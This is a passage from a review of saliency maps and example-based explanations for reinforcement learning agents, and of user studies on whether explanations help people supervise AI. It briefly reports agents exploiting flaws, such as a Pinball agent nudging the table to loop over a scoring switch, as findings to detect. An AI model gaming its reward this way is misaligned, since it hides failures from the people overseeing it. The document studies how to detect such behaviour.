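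Suppose an agent is playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Its logits for moving left, staying and moving right are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Blurring the ball changes them to 0.8, 1.1 and −0.6. The squared changes are 1.44, 0.36 and 0.16, and the ball's saliency score is half their sum, or 0.98. Blurring a corner of the wall instead gives logits of 1.9, 0.5 and −0.9, for a score of 0.01. The saliency map would therefore show the ball brightly and the corner barely at all.

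Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because covering a patch with a grey square adds edges and colour that could themselves affect the output. Gradient methods, which calculate the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, are faster but can pick out changes that make no physical sense. Blurring the ball in Pong, by contrast, only makes its position less certain. Applying the same procedure to the agent's estimate of its future reward gives a second map.

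However, the formula can give a high score to a patch that has nothing to do with the agent's choice. If blurring a patch lowered all three logits by 1, the patch would score 1.5, more than the ball, and look bright on the map. But the agent would be as likely to take each action as before, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

### Agents that succeed for the wrong reason

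Saliency maps are most useful when an agent scores well by a method that its designers would not accept. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such an agent, which scored far better than people at Atari's Pinball game. The researchers made their maps by working backwards through the network and dividing its output among the pixels. After long training, the maps stopped highlighting the flippers and highlighted a few high-scoring switches instead. The researchers then looked at the games and saw the agent nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over a switch indefinitely, which would have made a real pinball machine tilt and stop play.

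Nobody had planted this flaw, and it didn't show in the score. An attentive viewer might have noticed the idle flippers without a saliency map, but the map gave the researchers a reason to look.

Greydanus and colleagues describe a similar surprise in Pong. Their agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. When they watched the video, they thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. The maps highlighted little except the agent's paddle as the ball approached, so the researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against a predictable opponent. This interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because the method blurs only the current frame. The ball could look unimportant because the agent's memory already held its path.

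#### The Breakout study

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether non-experts could use the maps to recognise a bad agent. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each Breakout frame that encoded an expert agent's probable move. One agent learned to imitate the expert with these hints and overfit to them, relying on a feature absent from the normal game. A control agent received random values in the same pixels and had to learn from the game itself. Both played at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

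Thirty-one students watched videos of two agents and judged which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| What students saw | Can't tell | Chose the overfit agent | Chose the control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18 after they saw the saliency maps. Those who switched generally said they did so because they saw that the other agent focused on "the green dots". Before seeing the maps, 67.7% of students said the overfit agent mainly used the ball to make decisions. Afterwards, the same share said it mainly used the hint pixels.

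This is good evidence that a map can reveal something that video does not. Prototypes might not have helped, because frames from both agents would have looked like normal Breakout with some dots at the top. But all the students saw the plain videos before the maps, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test. They had also put the flaw in one small, fixed place where nothing relevant to the game should be, which made it unusually easy to spot on a map. Even so, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the control agent.

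The students also judged which of two agents was better overall and did not have to predict when either would fail. A supervisor who knew that an agent relied on hint pixels could predict that it would fail without them.

### SARFA and the chess study

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, tried to stop saliency maps from highlighting features that have nothing to do with the chosen action. In their chess example, the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's own queen worsens White's position whatever move White plays, so older methods highlight that queen even though it has no part in the trap. They may also highlight a black pawn whose removal makes a different bishop move more attractive.

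Their method, Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), needs the agent's Q-values, its estimates of how good each move is. A program removes one piece at a time and gets new Q-values. It turns the values into shares that add up to 1 and calculates how far the share of the chosen move â falls:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Here s is the original position and s′ is the position without the piece. If removing the piece makes every move worse by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

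Next, the program leaves out the chosen move and calculates the shares of the remaining moves before and after the removal. It measures the difference between these two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which is 0 when they are identical. This gives a number K that falls from 1 towards 0 as the removal disturbs the other moves more:

K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, a type of average that is low whenever either of them is low:

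S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose there are three legal moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent chooses the first.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight that makes the move work | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Queen that helps every move equally | −1, −2, −3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pawn that was blocking the third move | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

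SARFA removes the queen from the map. The pawn is dimmer than the knight but still visible, so the penalty for disturbing other moves is fairly mild in this invented case.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 strong amateur chess players, with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000. The players saw 15 puzzles, each with no map or with one of three kinds of map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
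|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object-based method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

With SARFA, players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than with no map, and solved them faster. This is direct evidence that a saliency map can improve performance at a task people care about. Players did much worse with the other maps than with no map, so the choice of saliency method can matter more than whether players get a map at all. Puri and colleagues say that Greydanus and colleagues' maps confused players by highlighting irrelevant pieces. They also describe the object-based maps as "marginally better" than no map, which their own figures contradict.

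The study is weaker evidence that saliency maps help people supervise an agent. Stockfish plays far better than the participants, so a map of the pieces behind its move is a hint to the solution. If the engine had chosen a bad move, a clear map might have led players to the same mistake. The players never had to decide whether to trust the engine. Each puzzle was also a separate decision, so errors could not compound.

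### Object saliency in Pac-Man

The object-based method comes from Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. Their program finds each object on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures, covers it with the background colour, and calculates the change in the chosen action's Q-value:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

Here s_o is the screen without the object. If the value is 10 with a ghost present and 14 without it, w is −4, and the map marks the ghost as bad for the agent. A row of dots might have a positive w. Unlike a plain heat map, this map therefore shows whether each object raises or lowers the agent's expected reward.

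The researchers tested these maps on 40 people. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pacman twice, then saw three frames of object saliency and had to say whether the frames came from that clip. They did in half of the trials. In the rest, the frames came from a clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants answered correctly 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so people may need practice to read such maps.

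In the second task, participants watched a clip and predicted Pac-Man's next move. After the clip, one group saw three saliency frames and was right 58.0% of the time, while the other saw ordinary screenshots of the same moments and was right 56.5% of the time. The difference was not significant. The saliency frames left out the maze and did not identify the objects, so each group had information the other lacked. A group shown both might have done better than either.

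Results varied widely between situations, which the averages don't show. In one situation, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted that it would go for the cherry, as a human player might, while 60% of the saliency group correctly predicted that it would continue down. Screenshots worked better in another situation. Maps may help most when the agent's priorities differ from a person's, and Iyer and colleagues suggest identifying such cases in advance.

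### Whether the maps are faithful

People can find a saliency map convincing even if it does not reflect the agent's decision. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing the maps look. They therefore used computational tests to evaluate five perturbation methods on agents that play four Atari games.

One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A faithful map should change greatly, because the agent no longer chooses actions the same way. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomized. Huber and colleagues largely fixed this by measuring only the change in the network's output for the chosen action. Their result supports Puri and colleagues' criticism that the original formula mixes all the actions together.

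Another test started with a fully covered screen and uncovered it a few pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. For the Ms. Pacman agent, SARFA scored much better than a random map when black covered the hidden pixels (1.70 versus 0.06), but worse when random noise covered them (−0.74 versus −0.22). Changing how SARFA itself altered the image reversed this pattern.

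No method did well in every version. SARFA was best at finding what affected the choice of action, while covering patches was best at finding what affected the expected reward. Someone who wants a faithful map must therefore decide what it should explain and which kind of change to the image is meaningful.

### The causal objection

Even a map that correctly identifies important pixels can mislead people about what the agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

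Atrey and colleagues argue that blurring pixels can't show whether such claims are true, because it produces images the game would never show, and the network's response to them may mean little. A claim about tunnels or enemies is also about objects in the game, and many different objects and situations can produce the same bright pixels. They therefore used a version of Atari that let them change the game itself, for example by moving an enemy, and checked whether the maps changed as the explanation predicted. They tested three explanations with several kinds of saliency map.

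In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind the wall. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became dimmer when it was on the left and brighter when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended on the tunnel's location, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

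The other tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, perhaps because the agent used it to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score stayed close to its normal pattern.

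This result partly supports the maps. They marked the score as important, and tampering with it did harm the agent's performance. But they did not show how the agent used the score or when that use would go wrong, which matters more to a supervisor. Someone watching the maps while the score changed at random would have seen much the same pattern as usual, even when the agent was on course to die early.

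The last explanation was that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies, since enemies seemed brighter on the saliency map when they were close. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect. The researchers had seen a pattern that was not there, and a driver glancing at a heat map could easily make the same mistake.

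Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory. The maps can suggest what an agent might have learned, but other evidence has to confirm it. The experiments show that plausible explanations drawn from the maps can fail when tested. They do not show that every such explanation is wrong, because they covered two games and agents from one training algorithm.

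### Using maps to choose what to test

Defenders of saliency maps can accept this conclusion, because a method that helps researchers choose good tests is still valuable. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim so that an experiment could refute it, stating which objects are bright on the map, what this implies the agent has learned to recognise, and how that leads the agent to behave.

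*Understanding RL Vision* gives an example from CoinRun, a game in which the agent must avoid hazards to reach a coin. The researchers used attribution to find features in the network that seemed to detect buzzsaws, then edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to those features. Collisions with buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it hit them in 32.20% of levels, so attribution had found part of the mechanism but not all of it.

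Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, answer the objection more systematically. They add up the saliency that falls on each object, average it over a fixed set of screens, and track this average throughout training. Because the screens stay the same, any change must come from the agent's learning. They then test their findings by changing the game.

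In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. Three of the four algorithms reached similar scores, so reward alone would not have revealed this difference. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at times during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the displayed score or the colour of the outer wall, both of which had little saliency, did not measurably affect any of the agents.

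In this experiment, saliency was related to which agents would fail and under what change, which someone deciding how far to trust them would want to know. The main pattern also appeared with three other saliency methods. But the experiment involved no human participants, and the researchers used averages over many screens, comparisons between agents and further tests, none of which a driver would have when looking at one heat map for two seconds. The method also requires someone to label the objects first, and it can miss relations such as distance and speed.

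Researchers still use saliency maps as diagnostic tools. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) applies gradient maps to a space-shooting game and reports that, as the image becomes sharper, one network design concentrates on a smaller share of the screen, mostly the agent's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) uses maps to track how an agent's reliance on the aircraft's position, restricted airspace and the target changes during a flight. It takes high saliency for the target as a sign of the agent's "precision and intent", the kind of interpretation Atrey and colleagues would want tested.

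### What a map leaves out

A saliency map shows where changing the input would change the output, but it does not show why. A highlighted pedestrian could mean that the car is braking for a person or that it has mistaken the person for a lane marker. Some causes do not appear at all. Puri and colleagues point out that SARFA works by removing things, so it can't highlight an empty square, although an open line is often the reason for a chess move. A driver may also pull out because a lane is empty. SARFA also tests one feature at a time. If two traffic lights both show red, hiding either one leaves the other visible, so the map could show both as unimportant even if the agent depends on them.

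A saliency map of one decision also doesn't show what the agent will do next. In Ms. Pacman, it might highlight a ghost whether the agent is fleeing or starting a chase. This may partly explain why people in Towers and colleagues' survey identified the agent's goal only 22.5% of the time with SARFA maps, compared with 53.0% with example videos and 25% by guessing. Towers and colleagues add that such maps work only if people and the network agree about which features matter for a given goal. Similarly, in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that maps for image classifiers helped people notice what the system was sensitive to but gave very limited help in predicting its output.

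Finally, a map does not show whether the action is a good one. Object saliency comes closest because it marks objects as good or bad, but it bases these labels on the agent's own Q-values. If those values overestimate the reward for driving through a gap, the map will mark the gap as good. Greydanus and colleagues could tell that their Ms. Pacman agent was playing badly when its maps failed to highlight a ghost, because they already knew that ghosts were dangerous. A missing highlight on a pedestrian might alert a driver in the same way, but a highlighted pedestrian would be little reassurance, since the driver would still have to watch whether the car slowed down.

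## The case that explanations of either kind mostly raise agreement

A driver who sees a pedestrian highlighted on the car's heat map, or a prototype that resembles the road ahead, has a reason to feel reassured, whether or not the car is about to brake. Sceptics think most explanations mainly make a decision more persuasive, even when it is wrong. If so, prototypes and saliency maps could both raise trust without helping people tell good decisions from bad ones, and it would matter little which a driver saw. The sceptics make an exception for explanations that let a person check the answer with little effort.

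Most of the evidence for this view comes from single-decision tasks in which an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final choice. Researchers can then count how often people accept good and bad advice.

### Persuasion without better judgement

When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, simply persuading them to agree with it will improve their results. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time and the AI was right 87.0% of the time. People who saw the AI's advice with explanations reached 74.6%, but they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. Zhang and colleagues noticed in the same results that people had become more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

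In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight experiments with this pattern and designed their own to avoid it. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying it would bring little benefit. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, each version of each task had about 100 participants. Those classifying reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

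Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer, the text equivalent of a saliency map. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. With beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. An explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out on average.

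Explanations written by a person did no better than automatic ones, so poor explanation quality was not the cause. The explanations' one-sidedness may have contributed. Participants who also saw the words that counted against the AI's answer were less likely to agree with it when the AI's confidence was low. But they were not significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer.

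The book reviews were an exception. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less. The persuasive effect may therefore be weaker when people can recognise errors without help.

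Zhang and colleagues provide more limited support for the sceptics. They thought an ambivalent explanation should make people wary, and tested this by asking participants to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and chose between them. Showing the AI's confidence had the intended effect, with participants switching to its prediction more often when its confidence was high. Showing how much each feature had contributed did not have this effect, and participants switched about equally often at every level of confidence, as they did with no explanation.

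Zhang and colleagues compared only nine people who saw these explanations with other groups of nine, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. They also found no general rise in agreement, so the experiment supports the claim that feature explanations do not help people tell when the AI is right, but not the claim that they persuade. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) similarly reports that people were somewhat able to tell when the AI was right and that explanations did not significantly change this.

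More agreement can help, since people often rely too little on good advice, as Berger and colleagues found. But supervising a car differs from taking advice, because a driver who accepts everything the car does is no longer supervising it.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) addresses why explanations occasionally help. Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

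Fok and Weld's main illustration is a maze. Suppose an AI says that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes much less time. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. If the drawn route does cross a wall, another route may still exist, so the check can confirm the AI's claim but cannot disprove it.

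Highlighted features rarely allow such a check. An AI can give a wrong answer for a believable reason, as when a heat map highlights the lane markings while the car steers too late. It can also give a right answer for a strange reason, and a person who notices only the strange reason may reject a good decision. Even a person who spots an error saves no time, because they still have to solve the problem.

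Fok and Weld sort 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In 24 it did not, and in 21 of those, people and AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In the other three they did beat it, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. In all five results where the explanation let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone.

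Fok and Weld drew this pattern from studies that were already finished. How easy an explanation is to check is partly a matter of judgement, and knowing the result could influence that judgement. Four of the five successes involved answering questions in words and the fifth involved a maze, so none shows what a checkable explanation of a photograph would look like. Only two of the 29 entries list examples or prototypes as the explanation, so the sceptical case is much better supported for highlighted features than for examples.

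Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support the same idea more directly. As Casolin and colleagues describe the work, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of following bad advice. Across five studies, explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance, and people used explanations more when they earned more for performing well.

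Neither prototypes nor saliency maps pass this test easily. A prototype of a left-hand bend lets a driver check that the agent has treated the road as a left-hand bend, but not that it will take the bend at a safe speed. Fok and Weld also think faithfulness matters less than checkability when someone is judging a single decision. The main technical advantage of a prototype agent such as PW-Net is that the comparison it shows produces the action. If Fok and Weld are right, this may do little to help a driver judge that action.

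### Examples and warnings given in advance

Designers could also explain a system before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment in which 418 people in the UK judged an AI that looked for skin cancer. Each person saw 15 photographs of skin lesions, each with the AI's melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the AI, and a saliency map. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100.

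Five groups received different introductions to the system. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw two examples each, both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The last group also saw one of each, with a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output.

The examples alone made no significant difference to trust or its calibration, whether they were confident or unconfident. The warning seems to have made people trust the system more, even though they learned from it that a small rotation can change the AI's diagnosis. Average trust was about 73 in the group that received the warning and about 67 in the group that saw no examples. Perhaps people took the warning as a sign of honesty, or perhaps any extra information was reassuring. But the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning did not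 differ significantly from the warned group, so the warning may not have been the cause.

It is also unclear whether the warning improved calibration. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance, using six measures of performance, including accuracy and the share of cancers detected. The group with the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The researchers averaged each person's ratings over the 15 cases, so the results mainly concern overall trust, not whether people trusted the right predictions.

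Participants saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but some of the effect may come from how calibration is calculated. Someone who would give any set a trust rating of 70 will be well calibrated on a set where the AI is 70% accurate and badly calibrated on one where it is 50% accurate, even if they never noticed how accurate it was. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

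Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. Everyone also saw a saliency map, so the experiment cannot isolate the maps' effect. The examples introduced the AI's scores and were not chosen to resemble the case being judged. The result casts doubt on using a few examples at the start to calibrate trust, but it is weak evidence about examples matched to each decision.

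### When examples help more than highlighted features

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) give the best reply to the sceptics in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They gave 26 people one of two tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 from a table of personal details, or guessing someone's profession from an online biography. Participants answered 16 cases alone, then answered the same cases with the AI's advice while thinking aloud. Half the cases came with weights or highlights showing which features had mattered, and the other half with the two most similar cases from the AI's training data. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases.

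On the income task, people were right about 61% of the time whether they worked alone or saw feature weights, but 71% of the time when they saw examples. On the biographies, they were right 60% of the time alone, 64% with highlights and 71% with examples. People and the AI together clearly did better than either alone only when people saw examples.

The income task has only two possible answers, so the counts Chen and colleagues report are enough to calculate d′, which measures how well people separate good advice from bad.

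| Information shown | Agreed with correct AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers, before seeing the AI's) | 95 of 130 | 46 of 78 | 0.39 |
| AI answer and feature weights | 56 of 65 | 32 of 39 | 0.17 |
| AI answer and similar examples | 59 of 65 | 24 of 39 | 1.03 |

Feature weights raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, as the sceptics predict. Examples raised agreement with right answers but hardly changed agreement with wrong ones. Overall, people agreed with the AI about equally often, in 88 of 104 cases with feature weights and 83 of 104 with examples. The examples therefore helped people choose which advice to accept and did not simply make them more cautious.

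The think-aloud recordings suggest why. Participants often found it hard to judge whether the AI had weighted a feature correctly, and some deferred to it because they had no strong view. One complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". Examples left people more room to form their own view first, and sometimes drew their attention to a feature they had missed.

But the most important clue seems to have been whether the AI had been wrong about similar cases, which participants could see because each example came with both the AI's answer and the correct one. On the income task, both examples showed an AI error in 13 of the 39 cases in which its advice was wrong, and participants answered 11 of these 13 correctly. They answered only 4 of the other 26 correctly (15%), compared with 18% when wrong advice came with feature weights. When the AI's advice was right, the two examples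 never both showed an error.

Most of the benefit in the income task thus came from showing people the AI's mistakes on similar cases. The pattern in the biography task was similar but less extreme. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly in 9 of the 10 cases where both examples exposed an error, and in 10 of the remaining 29. The examples may have had some value beyond the correct answers in this task, since people shown highlights were right in only 9 of 39 cases where the AI was wrong.

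This result is compatible with the sceptics' theory, because people who know that the AI was wrong about two similar cases can check its advice with little effort. The result is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Only 13 people did each task, most of them had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts, and thinking aloud probably made them read the explanations more carefully than usual. Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory.

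#### Examples without the correct answers

Casolin and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which the examples had no such labels. They asked 274 people to identify birds in photographs using reference pictures. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI identified 7 of the 12 birds correctly. Depending on their group, participants saw no explanation, a saliency map, two similar training images, or the two images with saliency maps on them.

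The table shows how often people corrected a wrong first answer after good advice, and how often they gave up a correct one after bad advice. The d′ values are calculated by treating these average rates as the shares of good and bad advice that people accepted.

| Explanation | Corrected a wrong answer after good advice | Gave up a correct answer after bad advice | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
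| None | 41.1% | 11.2% | 0.99 | 66.9% |
| Saliency map | 33.1% | 16.3% | 0.55 | 65.5% |
| Similar images | 49.0% | 20.7% | 0.79 | 65.4% |
| Similar images with saliency maps | 50.4% | 27.3% | 0.61 | 63.4% |

People who saw examples were more likely to accept good advice than people who saw only saliency maps, but also more likely to accept bad advice than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were significant when Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw examples. The d′ values, which measure how well people told good advice from bad, suggest that examples were somewhat better than saliency maps, but that no explanation was at least as good as either. These values are rough because the researchers assigned a score of 50% to participants who had no relevant cases. Final accuracy was also no higher with any explanation than without one.

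The second part of the experiment helps explain how examples can mislead. Participants had to guess from the explanation alone which species the AI would name. When the AI was wrong, people who saw good examples guessed its answer 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw good saliency maps. Casolin and colleagues call an example good if it matches the species the AI suggests. If the AI mistakes one sparrow species for another, it can show two convincing pictures of the wrong sparrow, which make its answer both easy to understand and seemingly right.

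#### The contrary result

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared the same two types of explanation on a larger scale. They asked 782 people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether the main tree species in an area was spruce or fir. Participants judged 32 cases, answering before and after they saw the AI's prediction. Some saw no explanation, while others saw feature weights, similar cases or descriptions of what would have changed the prediction. According to Casolin and colleagues, the feature explanations helped people accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones, but the examples did not.

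Prior knowledge probably accounts for some of the conflict. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests, and Wang and Yin conclude that explanations work very differently depending on how much people know about the task. Someone with views about crime can object when an AI puts too much weight on a defendant's age, but few people could object to the weight it gives an area's elevation. But knowledge should also help people judge whether two cases are alike, so it does not by itself explain why explanations based on features did better than those based on examples.

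The data format is a less convincing explanation. Two photographs of birds are easier to compare than two rows of a table, which would favour examples in image tasks. But Chen and colleagues' income task also used tables, and examples worked well there.

The way researchers chose the examples may matter more. Chen and colleagues took the two nearest cases, so a pair of AI errors was a strong sign that the AI might be wrong. They say Wang and Yin deliberately looked for examples with different correct answers. If every case comes with such examples, their disagreement is no longer a warning. The outcomes also differ in how predictable they are. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently, so even a very similar case may not show whether the AI is right.

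The experiments also required different amounts of effort from participants. Chen and colleagues met each participant on a video call and prompted those who fell silent, while Wang and Yin's participants worked through 32 cases without having to explain their thinking. People may need to study an example for a while before it helps, and participants in large experiments have less reason to do so. No experiment has varied the labels, the choice of examples, people's knowledge and their effort separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

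### What studies of image classifiers add

Classifying images is closer than classifying tables or reviews to the work of an agent that acts on what its camera sees. *HIVE* (2021) tested two heat-map methods, GradCAM and BagNet, and two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants generally believed a prediction was correct when they saw an explanation for it. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. The effect appeared with both types of explanation, so it is the most direct support for the sceptics' view that the choice between them matters little.

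The test may have been unfair to prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) points out that *HIVE* hid the scores for how strongly each prototype matched the image, and sorted the prototypes by class in a way the classifiers do not. It also criticises the detailed ratings asked of participants, because people differ greatly in how they put numbers on vague ideas. The hidden scores matter most here because supporters of prototypes expect people to treat a low match as a warning, and participants who could not see the scores had less reason to doubt a prediction.

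Results for saliency maps are mixed. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, includes an experiment by Alipour and colleagues with an AI that answered questions about images. Saliency maps helped people predict the AI's accuracy, but only when the AI was wrong. This would be useful to a supervisor, and it is the opposite of what would happen if the maps simply persuaded people to agree with the AI. Another experiment in the review, by Biessmann and Refiano, found that maps that people could easily use also carried a risk that they would copy the AI's errors.

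Saliency maps do not always make people more confident either. People who saw the maps that Alqaraawi and colleagues tested predicted a classifier's output somewhat better, at 60.7% correct, but were no more confident in their answers. The persuasive effect is common, but it seems to depend on the task and on whether people can spot the AI's mistakes for themselves.

### Whether the effect carries over to sequential tasks

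Some evidence suggests a similar effect with agents. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations reported more trust in the system than people who did not (p ≈ 0.034), but this does not show that they accepted more bad decisions. The experiments on separate cases measured acceptance more directly, but supervising an agent differs from taking advice in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker.

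#### Feedback

Seeing the results of an agent's actions may not be enough to correct misplaced trust. Bansal and colleagues' participants got feedback after every answer, and explanations still made them accept more wrong advice on two of the three tasks. Feedback seemed to help only with the book reviews, where the AI's errors were easy to see.

A driver gets constant feedback, but nearly all of it is favourable if the car drives well. After hundreds of uneventful junctions, a reassuring explanation at the next one will be easy to believe. This effect might well be weaker in a game where the agent visibly fails every few minutes. Feedback can also arrive too late to be linked to the decision that caused the problem. If a car chooses the wrong lane and has to brake hard half a minute later, the driver may blame the braking and keep trusting the way the car chooses lanes.

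#### Time pressure

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review and about a minute to answer a logic question. A driver has far less time, and according to the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people under such pressure will accept more decisions without checking them. But a driver with no time to look at an explanation cannot be persuaded by it, so severe time pressure could remove both the benefits and the harms of explanations.

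Another difference is that people in the advice experiments had to enter an answer for every case, whereas a driver who does nothing accepts the car's decision, even if they were still looking at the explanation and had not made up their mind. An explanation that takes attention away from the road could therefore increase over-reliance without persuading the driver.

Designers can avoid the time limit by showing prototypes before the drive, as Vamshi and Yang did with their car-racing agent. Ventura and colleagues' results suggest that such introductions may have little effect. But the examples in that study showed what the AI's scores meant, while prototypes are supposed to show which situations the agent is used to.

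#### Several acceptable actions

Many driving decisions have no single correct answer, which makes them harder to check. Fok and Weld describe a version of the maze with three exits, where the AI must say which is nearest. They expect that drawing the route to one exit would no longer help, because a person would still have to find the routes to the other two. Similarly, a driver who could see the car's planned path could check that it will miss a cyclist, but not that overtaking now is better than waiting. Heat maps and prototypes don't show the path, so a driver can't use them to check even that the car will miss the cyclist.

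When several actions are reasonable, it is easier to find a believable reason for a bad one, so explanations could be more persuasive than in tasks with clear answers. This should matter less for gross failures such as leaving the road, which a driver can recognise without knowing the best action.

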